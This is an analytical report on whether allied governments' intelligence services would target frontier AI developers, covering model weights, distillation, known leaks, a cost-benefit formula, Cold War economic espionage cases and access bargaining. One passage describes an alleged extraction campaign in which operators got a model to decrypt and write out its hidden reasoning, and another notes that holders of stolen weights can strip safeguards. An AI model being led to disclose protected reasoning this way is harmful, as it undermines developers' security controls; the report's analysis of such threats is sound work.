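# Whether allied intelligence services would target frontier AI developers

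## What allied targeting would mean and how to weigh it

A handful of American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, and much of the world rents them. Ministries and firms in countries allied with the United States use models that they could not easily build themselves, on terms that an American company or the American government can change. Allied targeting would mean that an allied government's intelligence service spies on one of these companies, either to copy a model or to learn what the company is doing. The service might break into the company's networks, recruit an employee, intercept messages or bug a room.

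Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an allied intelligence service stole a frontier model, so any judgment about whether one would must rest on motives, past cases of spying between allies, and technical facts about what a thief could take and use. Allied services might try to steal the models, hold back because they value the alliance more, or watch the companies closely without taking the models.

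### The parties

An allied service is the intelligence service of a state that has a defence treaty or a long-standing security partnership with the United States. The treaty allies are the other members of NATO, plus Japan, South Korea, Australia and a few more. Some of them also belong to a much closer group, the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), whose signals-intelligence agencies have pooled intercepted communications since the early Cold War. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but its services have worked with the American ones for decades. A Canadian agency that depends on shared intercepts has different things to lose than a French agency outside that arrangement.

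The possible targets are frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he told them that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a few firms. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, similarly say that a small number of private labs develop frontier AI and face threats from states that no single company can handle alone. These developers are not all based entirely in the United States, since Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models, has its headquarters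 in London.

An ally today has lawful access, meaning it can use a model under a contract, licence or agreement between governments. It can also download open-weight models, which their developers have published for anyone to run. Some governments want more than this and talk of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can run, and in the strong sense also build, without another state's permission. This builds on the older idea of strategic autonomy, a state's ability to act on its own decisions without an ally's consent. A government with this ambition has a reason to want what the American companies have.

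### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, focused on protecting them because so much expense ends up in one file. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone who wanted to reproduce such weights from scratch would need the computing power, the data and the know-how. Someone who already has the file needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power for inference, which is the running of a trained model to get answers. RAND put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. These are old figures for old models, but what matters is that training costs far more than inference. However, the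 file runs to terabytes, which gives a defender a better chance of noticing when someone moves it.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how used to train a model, are much harder to protect than the weights because they are held in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's researchers point out that an architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, that many more employees have to know it, and that an engineer can simply remember it. The best-known criminal case in AI concerns this kind of information. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that investigators believed he had started in 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology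 officer. The obvious way to gain access to such insights is to get a job at the developer. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more of them.

A service might also want neither of these, only to know what a developer's internal models can already do, what it will release next, and which governments will get it. On 2 December 2026, for example, American security agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that these posed no immediate and widespread threat to it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) says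 the companies gave their warnings privately before the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence agency, told operators of sensitive networks to hurry to new encryption. An allied service that protects its own government's secrets with the same methods would badly want to hear of such discoveries early. It would not need the model for that, since one email or conversation might be enough. Constantin lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have put espionage on Silicon Valley's agenda, and a bug can pick up plans and methods but not weights.

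### Spying, stealing and distilling

State espionage is spying that a government service carries out or directs. If a European start-up bribed an OpenAI engineer on its own initiative, that would be trade-secret theft by a company from an allied country, which is a matter for the courts and tells us little about that country's intelligence services. American law makes roughly this distinction. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 has one section for trade-secret theft that the thief intends or knows will benefit a foreign government, and another for theft that benefits some other party. The first section makes no exception for friendly governments. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a service can give what it steals to a national company, and a government can know that its companies are stealing secrets and not stop them.

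Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do it to their own models to make cheaper versions. To distill a competitor's model, a developer opens many accounts, sends questions chosen to draw out the model's best work, and trains on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges out of its Claude models, as Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported. Such a campaign produces an imitation of the model without taking the original weights.

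People still call this theft. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google describes it as intellectual property theft through legitimate access routes rather than break-ins, and Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, on "theft via distillation". A headline about stolen models may therefore refer to customers using false names rather than to a break-in or espionage.

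### What the public record holds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody has tied either leak to an intelligence service.

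There was also a rumour of a worse incident. In April 2025 the founders of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, said that officials and data-centre operators had told them attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top American company's AI data centre. TIME's *Exclusive Report* carried the claim but did not name the company or mention weights. Even if the claim is true, the attackers may have stolen something quite different from a model.

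There have been many accusations since December 2025, and those against named parties concern Chinese companies. OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot AI of a campaign, begun on 1 July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. Operators copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and got the model in another to decrypt it and write it down. But OpenAI also said that nobody had broken its encryption or compromised a database, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, so this was distillation again. The campaigns in the US agencies' advisory of 8 September 2026, which MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* describes, were also distillation. Google blamed private companies "all over the world", along with researchers, if Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly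 Worried About Theft* quotes Google correctly. That might include companies in allied countries, but distillation by those companies would not be espionage by their governments.

Claims about actual spies have less support. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that there was a 90 per cent chance that China already has spies inside both companies. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports the remark and the response of Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, who called it irresponsible. Coxon may well be right, but his estimate alone does not establish that.

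On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the same story, notes that the assessment concerns how well the companies could resist an attack and does not establish that anyone has stolen a model. Alper wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known. "Few" is a little looser than "none confirmed", but the two old leaks could account for the difference. The finding of December 2025 therefore still stands a year later, and no allied service appears in the record.

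The absence of known cases is less reassuring than it seems, because a service that copied a model and kept quiet would leave the same record. The people looking for theft are also focused on other countries, as when Khanna asked the five companies about attempts by China and other hostile actors. An official who discovered theft by a friendly government would also have reasons to raise it in private. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence against frequent, clumsy theft by allies, but little evidence against rare, skilful theft.

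### When an operation would pay

With so little direct evidence, it helps to set out what a sensible government would weigh before it approved an operation. Five quantities and a chance of success will do:

- V is the value of what the service would take.
- A is the value of the best lawful alternative, such as a paid subscription, an agreement with Washington or an open-weight model.
- p is the chance that the operation succeeds.
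- C is what the operation costs in money, people and tools.
- q is the chance of exposure, which means that someone discovers the operation and also attributes it to the state behind it.
- L is the loss if that happens, including the loss of lawful access.

If the government does nothing, it has A. If it goes ahead, it has V with probability p and is left with A otherwise, and it pays C for certain and L with probability q. Its expected result is p × V + (1 − p) × A − C − q × L. Subtract the A that it would have had anyway, and the operation pays if

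**p × (V − A) > C + q × L**

A government that can already rent a model would gain only V − A by stealing it, where V is the value of owning the model and A is the value of renting it. This difference matters more than V itself, even if V is very large.

The numbers below are invented and their units are arbitrary. They only illustrate how the comparison works. In all three rows, p is 0.3, C is 0.5 and q is 0.2.

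| Invented case | V − A | L | p × (V − A) | C + q × L | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Exposure costs more | 10 | 15 | 3 | 3.5 | No |
| Exposure costs more and lawful access has worsened | 14 | 15 | 4.2 | 3.5 | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in the penalty for getting caught (L), and theft stops being worthwhile at L = 12.5. The bottom row has the same penalty as the middle one, but the ally has less to fall back on (a lower A), so theft is worthwhile again. A can drop suddenly. It did for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (the June 2026 directive).

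The bottom row probably understates the effect of cutting off lawful access, because good access discourages theft in two ways. It makes up A, and it is also part of what an exposed ally would forfeit in L. If A falls by 4, and L therefore also falls by 4, to 11, the right-hand side is 2.7 instead of 3.5 and the operation is easily worthwhile.

Defenders can change the other terms. The turnstiles and "tented spaces" that Constantin describes at OpenAI's offices lower p and raise C for friendly and hostile spies alike. Deterrence affects L. When Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, the top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The attacker's capability matters too, and RAND ranks it on a five-step scale of operational capacity (OC), from amateurs to the top-priority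 operations of the most capable states.

A service would have to make the comparison separately for each thing it might want. Weights could have the highest V but a low p, while a developer's release plans might be worth much less but be very easy to overhear. The same government could therefore reasonably decide to read executives' mail but not try to steal the weights. It would also have to consider how many operations it runs, because each one adds to the risk of exposure. If five operations each have an independent 0.2 chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about two in three.

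All of this assumes that someone does the calculation, and often nobody does. Services collect out of habit and under standing orders, and an officer whose list of priorities includes "advanced technology" will not ask for a fresh judgement on each new company. Services also like to keep their options open. One might secretly gain access to a developer's network, take nothing, and wait to see whether Washington cuts its country off. That operation fails the test on today's values but may go ahead anyway. The value of the option could be added to V, but an operation's sponsor can assign any value to an option on an unknown future, so the formula would no longer rule anything out.

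L also depends on whose losses are counted. The service gets the credit for a success, but if an operation comes to light, much of the loss falls on the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the companies that lose their access. A service that counts only its own share of L will therefore judge some operations worthwhile that its government, if consulted, would have considered mistakes.

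## The case that allied services would target AI developers

A limited search found nobody who argues in print that a particular ally would target an AI developer. The closest claim is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which says that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. A footnote adds that other powers probably have too, without naming them or giving evidence. Most people who write about stolen models are worried about rivals. War on the Rocks (2025) warns of China and Russia, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) is about keeping a national AI project out of China's reach. In the scenario that Dean helped to build in *Security Forecast* (2025), China steals the leading American model in early 2027. These writers want to help the United States stay ahead of its adversaries, so one would not expect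 them to dwell on its allies.

The case therefore has to be assembled from its parts. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Governments spy on friends when enough is at stake.
2. Frontier AI is a large enough stake.
3. A country that depends on a supplier who can cut it off has an additional reason to spy on that supplier.
4. At least one allied service has stolen industrial secrets from American companies before, so an alliance does not rule it out.

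If all of this is true, some allied service is probably collecting intelligence on frontier developers already, or will start when its government feels threatened enough. Whether the service would also take the model weights depends on what its government wants them for.

### What is at stake for an ally

Intelligence services tend to collect information on whatever worries their ministers. In the 1990s the CIA moved effort away from Russia and other traditional targets and towards economic questions. A former intelligence specialist told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that economic issues had become prominent in the Clinton administration and the agencies were following the policy-makers. The same could happen with AI without anyone in an allied government deciding to betray the United States. When ministers ask what the next models will be able to do, their questions become collection requirements,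 and AI developers in San Francisco hold many of the answers.

Ministers are being pressed on the subject. Shortly after the June 2026 directive, the deputy Xavier Albertini told the French parliament that a decisive battle was under way almost unnoticed, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*. In July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which warned that Europe could remain a vulnerable user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

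How much is at stake depends on what one expects AI to become. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, expect it to reshape the balance of power among nations. They wrote for OpenAI, which has an interest in people believing this, but they also drew on interviews with senior national security leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes a scenario in which development stays enormously expensive, AI systems begin to improve themselves, and the middle powers never catch up. A government that expects this has a reason to steal a model early, while it could still help with research on the next one, because a theft after the gap has opened might come too late.

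A government that expects AI to become a cheap commodity has much less reason to risk spying on an ally's developers, and some evidence supports that expectation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore build the equivalent of last year's model itself. Governments that think they need the latest models have the strongest reason to steal them.

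They are most likely to think so in cyber security. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that an ally could run without anyone's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get this performance. This gives a service that wants to break into other people's networks a reason to steal the weights, because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards, which no subscription allows.

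### Sovereign AI

Several allied governments are spending heavily on AI of their own but remain far behind. France has the strongest claim to a developer of its own, Mistral AI. When the company appeared before a National Assembly committee, the chair called it an exception and noted that all its main competitors were from outside Europe (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*). France is also building what Chatham House, the British policy institute, describes as Europe's largest AI campus, in partnership with an Abu Dhabi state investment fund and the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

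France has the backing of the European Union, which has set a target of mobilising €200 billion through a programme called InvestAI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the money is to seed four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has some 550,000. Chatham House puts the EU's €20 billion for a network of computing centres at about 5 per cent of the $500 billion for Stargate, an American data-centre project.

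Britain lost control of a leading lab when Google bought London-based DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014. The British government does not decide who gets DeepMind's models. Chatham House puts private investment in British AI at $4.5 billion in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States.

Japan has a more limited aim. It funds domestic models and computing power as a fallback while still buying from abroad. Even so, Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for more than two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed. The Tokyo company Sakana AI sells Fugu Ultra, which passes work between publicly available models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the company's claim that this offers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and matches Anthropic's Mythos. Sakana can replace one American lab's model with another,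 but if Washington restricted all of them at once, it would have to rely on whatever models remained.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Those two countries have about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power and produced all fifty of the top-ranked models.

Theft looks cheap next to these sums. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of one to three billion dollars for a single frontier model in late 2027. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a standard operation by a leading cyber power might have a budget of up to $10 million. Suppose a government would otherwise have spent $1 billion to build an equivalent model. In the terms used earlier, V − A is then $1 billion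 and C is $10 million. If exposure did no harm, the operation would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 per cent. If such a government held back, it would therefore be because it expected to fail or feared getting caught, not because of the operation's price.

This calculation flatters theft, though, because few governments would really have spent the billion instead of renting a model.

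Stolen weights would also give an ally sovereign AI only in the weaker sense. A single European gigafactory would have more than enough processors to run the model for the ally's ministries, but the ally would not have learned how to build the next model, and would have to steal that one too or fall behind again. Nevo thinks a stolen model could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Even so, a government serious about building its own models should want the algorithmic insights at least as much as the weights.

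### Strategic autonomy and the example of Galileo

The American military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use it for free, but Europe spent billions on its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because it wanted control. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They see a close parallel with AI, because a promise never to cut off an ally is never fully credible. They think such promises are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to Washington.

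Countries under American military protection spent a great deal to duplicate a navigation system that America provided for free. This is good evidence of motive. If they would do that for navigation, they plausibly also want AI that nobody else can turn off.

But Europe built Galileo openly, and in 2004 it signed an agreement with the United States to make Galileo and GPS work together. On its face, the example supports the opposite view, that allies who dislike depending on America respond with public money and negotiation.

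Galileo is strong evidence of how much allies want independence, but it is little evidence of whether they would steal to get it, because theft would not have given Europe a navigation system. The workings of the civilian GPS signal were already public, and Europe lacked satellites, which it had to build and launch. By contrast, someone who copies an AI model's file has most of what there is to have. Europe could also take its time. Galileo began its initial services in December 2016, more than sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal, and a position fix was as useful then as it had been in 2000, whereas an AI model that took sixteen years to build would be worthless by the time it was finished.

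A stolen model would also provide narrower autonomy than Galileo, which airlines, farmers and telephone makers can all use because it is public. A government could not openly give a stolen model to its hospitals and banks. It could keep a copy in reserve for its armed forces and intelligence services, in case Washington cut off access during a dispute. That would be a real gain in autonomy, but the copy would lose value with every new generation of models.

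### Helping a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government backs as its country's main competitor in an industry. A champion with stolen weights could offer a model of American quality without paying to train it, and many European customers would presumably like to buy one from a domestic supplier. With stolen methods, it could train its own models more cheaply and skip experiments that an American company had already found useless.

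Intelligence services have helped companies before, typically by giving them a look at a competitor's bid. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans* describes an American example. US intelligence learned what a French bidder was offering Brazil, including the financing terms, and the Brazilians broke off talks with the French and gave the contract to Raytheon. The source is an opinion essay, so its claim that the intelligence decided the outcome warrants some caution. But the example shows why a bid is convenient to steal. It amounts to a few figures, which a handful of executives use once, in private, without needing to know where they came from. Nobody has to keep the figures after the customer signs.

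Weights are much harder to exploit in secret. To profit from them commercially, the champion has to put the model on sale, where its original developer can buy access and test it for months. A copied model would share response patterns, mistakes and oddities with the original, and further training would disguise only some of them. The champion's own engineers would also know whether their company had trained a frontier model, because training one takes thousands of processors and costs an enormous amount. A company that produced one without a training run would have to let many people into the secret, or lie to them and to its investors. In Europe it would have to lie to regulators too, since the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training, including the computing power used.

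The champion could instead keep the stolen model hidden and distill it into a model of its own. Theft would add less in this case, because companies can attempt distillation without espionage. But with a stolen copy, the developer could not block the champion's accounts or hide the model's reasoning.

Research methods are closer to a commercial bid as a target for theft. Dean's definition of a successful theft of secrets concerns the ten most important kilobytes of a developer's recent findings, or a few pages of text. An engineer who received one good idea from those pages could present it as his own, and nobody could prove otherwise by querying the finished model. An allied service that wanted to help a company at home would do best to steal research findings, prices or release plans.

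### The record of allied industrial espionage

The best-documented precedent comes from France, whose foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, recruited spies in the European branches of IBM, Texas Instruments and other American electronics companies in the late 1980s. Time's *When Friends Become Moles* attributed the story to American officials and the French magazine *L'Express*. The spying benefited Groupe Bull, a struggling state-owned computer maker. Statewatch's *France* reports that the service recruited senior managers in the French subsidiaries of American firms and let graduate students postpone their military service if they took jobs at American technology companies. It also reports that in one case the service stole prototypes of a "smart pen" from the Paris hotel room of visiting American businessmen.

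These accounts rely on the accusers, but Claude Silberzahn, who ran the DGSE from 1989 to 1993, admitted on German television that his service had spied on foreign companies and passed business and technical information to French ones. Karacs, a newspaper correspondent in Bonn, reported the interview. A former chief's admission is about as good as evidence gets in this field, but it was general and does not confirm the accounts of the student recruits or the pen.

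Much of this happened in Europe, where the DGSE could approach French citizens in their own country. An allied service could do the same today, because the large American AI developers have offices in allied capitals and hire locally.

In another French case, the government acknowledged in 1993 that its spies had been given instructions for an ambitious economic espionage operation in the United States in 1989 and 1990. A spokesman said that France no longer ran such operations. The Independent's *Business spy war erupts between US and France* reported the acknowledgement. It also reported a claim by American intelligence sources that France had just recalled two officials whom the Americans had caught trying to steal classified information about an experimental military aircraft. The target was Bell Textron in Texas, which makes the V-22 Osprey. Another report in The Independent said that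 the agents were after details of a marketing alliance with Westland, a British company. It is therefore uncertain what the two officials wanted at Bell, although the French acknowledgement of the instructions is solid.

French officials also said that Silberzahn and CIA head William Webster had agreed in January 1990 to stop spying on each other's government and commercial secrets. According to The Independent, the Bell affair ended that agreement, so it lasted a little over three years at most.

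The Americans also conducted economic espionage against allies. In 1995 France accused five Americans, some of them with diplomatic status, of economic espionage. They had allegedly tried to bribe French officials, so the targets were in government rather than at a company. The State Department denounced the story when it leaked, but within months the CIA's inspector general was investigating a bungled operation in France, which makes the core of the accusation hard to doubt. The French prime minister, Édouard Balladur, was fairly relaxed about it, remarking that such events "occur regularly on both sides of the Atlantic" (quoted in a Los Angeles Times editorial, 1995).

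Together with the Brazilian contract, that makes four cases, which are not enough to estimate how often such operations happen. They are all about thirty years old or more. They became public because somebody was caught or talked, and nobody knows how many other operations succeeded in secret or how many governments considered one and decided against it. Company secrets and state budgets are now both stored on networks that a service can attack from home, which changes the risks in ways that these cases cannot show.

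The witnesses also had interests of their own. American officials told Time that several foreign governments were stealing business secrets for their industries. *Corporate Targets*, a press article in the CIA's archive, reports officials as saying that several foreign services intercepted American companies' telexes, faxes and telephone calls. These officials may have been right, but they made their claims just as the Soviet threat was fading and their agencies needed a new one. Silberzahn claimed that the secret services of all the big democracies engage in economic espionage, but he had just confessed to it himself and so had a motive to believe that everyone did it.

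The firm evidence about allied services concerns only France. France has long insisted more on its independence from Washington than most allies have, and it kept its forces outside NATO's integrated military command at the time. Its conduct is therefore weak evidence of what Canada or Japan would do.

The French cases show that a treaty ally can steal from American technology companies while relying on American protection. France took that risk during the Cold War to help a failing computer manufacturer. A government that believed its future security depended on frontier AI would have a much stronger reason to do the same.

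## The case that allied services would hold back

A government that believes its future depends on frontier AI has a reason to steal it, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the country that supplies the best models. The case for restraint is that allies can bargain for the AI they need, that a stolen model would be a poor substitute for a service that the developer runs and keeps up to date, and that no sensible government would risk its whole relationship with Washington to steal one model. In the terms used earlier, V − A would be small and L enormous, so an operation would not be worthwhile even if it had a good chance of success.

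Several writers have worked out in some detail how allies should bargain for access. They write about access policy rather than espionage, so their proposals show an alternative to stealing but not what any intelligence service has decided. Their silence about theft is weak evidence that they oppose it, since someone who privately thought it the better plan would be unlikely to publish that advice.

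### Three plans for getting access

Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, advises "middle powers", roughly the countries that have money and industry but no frontier developer. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He thinks these countries can err by assuming that good AI will always be on sale somewhere and then scrambling for it too late, or by wasting years and fortunes on national models that never reach the frontier. He wants them to import the best models under several overlapping agreements and keep some weaker models of their own.

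Each part of the plan addresses a different risk. A supplier might raise its prices or sell a weaker version, so the buyer should be able to switch to another. A supplier might also ration its service, because running a model takes scarce processors that it would rather use for training or for customers at home. Leicht therefore recommends buying from data centres in several countries and building some domestically. The worst risk is that the supplier or its government cuts the buyer off. He admits that nobody can rule this out, but a government could run its national-security work in its own secure data centres, under contract with the developers, and European allies could keep a company like Mistral in business as a joint fallback. An ally with such a contract would already have much of what a stolen file could give it.

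In a June 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that a country could get access on good terms by offering a developer something like a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years. In return, the developer would guarantee the country the same models as the American market. He would rather make the deal with the company than with Washington, because the company would then have a reason to lobby against any restriction that forced it to break its contracts. The host country would also have some leverage over the company. Leicht explains in *Cut Off* that a developer that broke its promise could be left with an expensive data centre and no electricity.

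Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute is more combative. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* summarises his and other European researchers' comments on the June 2026 directive. Röttger does not believe that Europe can build models to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Others disagreed, including Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models.

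Judith Dada, a partner at the investment firm Visionaries Club, argues in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that Europe should support its own developers but also build up the power to negotiate, because those developers may fail. Her main proposal is a coalition of middle powers that bargains as a bloc. She also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5 per cent to 20 per cent within five years, largely by attracting American companies to build there. In exchange, those companies would have to agree to supply frontier AI for science, cyber defence and the armed forces. An ally would be most tempted to steal a model for the last two uses.

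Governments are already bargaining for access to advanced AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in early July 2026 the European Commission already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and was seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving the model to selected organisations. It also reports that the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI. The Commission's July action plan seeks, in the words of the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, "structured mechanisms for secure access" to advanced systems. This behaviour is consistent with a decision to hold back, but governments would act the same way in public without one.

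The results so far are mixed. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he did not think any existing data-centre deal guaranteed frontier access. Britain's technology agreement with the United States, which he considers close to the right model, ran into trouble when the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. OpenAI then backed out of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

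### What allies have to trade

The bargaining plans rely on the fact that the United States cannot build frontier AI alone. Dada lists what each ally could bring to a coalition:

- The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips.
- South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need.
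- Japan makes much of the other equipment in chip factories.
- Canada, France and Norway have plentiful energy.
- Germany has industrial data, and Britain has researchers and expertise in AI security.

Dada concedes that any one of these is fragile by itself. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, argues that even ASML, the strongest of them, has given Europe almost no real leverage and has mostly attracted American pressure, because the United States can answer any threat over chips with a bigger one over defence, finance or trade. Under President Biden, American officials "leaned hard" on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* (2025). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules also cover some equipment made abroad with American technology.

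Nobody has seriously tried a coalition, so none of this shows that one would fail. guywj favours trying one, partly because it would cost much less than a joint frontier model, but warns that Washington could get its members to leave one by one.

Allied countries also have leverage because their markets are large. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, and that America's data-centre boom is based on the expectation of customers all over the world. If he is right, losing Europe and Japan would do a developer serious financial harm. But in *Cut Off*, Leicht points out that each additional AI user takes up processors, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. While processors are scarce, a developer can do without some of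 its buyers.

Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026) point out in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* that being a large customer gives a country leverage over companies that want to keep its business, but much less over a government acting on security grounds. Leicht's own plan has the same weakness. He told 80,000 Hours that trading data centres for access mostly protects an ally's access to models already on the open American market. For restricted models like Mythos, or those the American government keeps for itself, data centres would matter less and security cooperation would matter more. The claim that allies can bargain for what they need is therefore weakest for the models an intelligence service would most want to steal.

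### What Washington could offer

*An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), written by Leicht and three co-authors for the Foundation for American Innovation, calls for a US export programme aimed at treaty allies and important undecided countries in the Global South. The "stack" is everything AI needs, from chips to finished applications. Leicht and his co-authors want the United States to become the world's default supplier before China has a credible alternative. They doubt that companies will manage this unaided, because buyers often cannot judge what AI will be worth to them, sellers struggle to coordinate and finance large projects, and companies prefer lucrative customers to strategically important ones.

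The American government would therefore organize exporters into consortia and influence what they sell. Its diplomats would find out what other countries want, respond to their worries about sovereignty and promote common standards. The government would also take on some of the financial risk where capital is short. In return, buyers would build their AI on American technology and align with American standards.

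An ally that accepted this bargain would have a better lawful alternative and more to lose. If its hospitals, banks and ministries ran on American AI, a rupture with Washington would hurt far more than it would today, which should make its government more cautious about what its spies do. But the ally would also have more to fear from being cut off, which would make a secret reserve copy more attractive. Which effect is stronger would depend on how much the ally trusted the supply to continue.

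Trade help alone does not create that trust. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* raises the possibility of a more direct exchange, in which the United States assures other countries of access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. Those commitments could easily include a promise not to spy on the developers. However, the paper lists trust in American assurances as one of the major obstacles, and Lawfare reports that the White House's science office has not guaranteed anyone uninterrupted access.

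### A copy or a service

Even a perfect copy of today's best model would not include the developer's processors or engineers, and it would soon be out of date. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and says the finished model would be useful for about three months. Stealing a model would avoid most of that cost, but the stolen model would also be useful for only about three months.

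A stolen copy of a model would also do little about the main harm of a cut-off. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, another researcher in The Decoder's summary, argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is used throughout the economy. If Washington restricted access during a dispute, ordinary companies would suffer as well as the armed forces. A stolen model would not help those companies if it had to stay secret.

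However, a service may want a model only for breaking into foreign networks or finding weaknesses in its own, rather than for use across the economy, and three months could be long enough for that. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a national developer a few months behind the frontier is of little strategic use, because a country should buy the best models if they are on sale, and a second-best model is not good enough if they are not. This reasoning does not rule out theft in the same way, because a successful thief would briefly hold the best model. Whether a copy is a poor substitute depends on how quickly it loses its value for the service's purposes, which would take technical evidence to establish.

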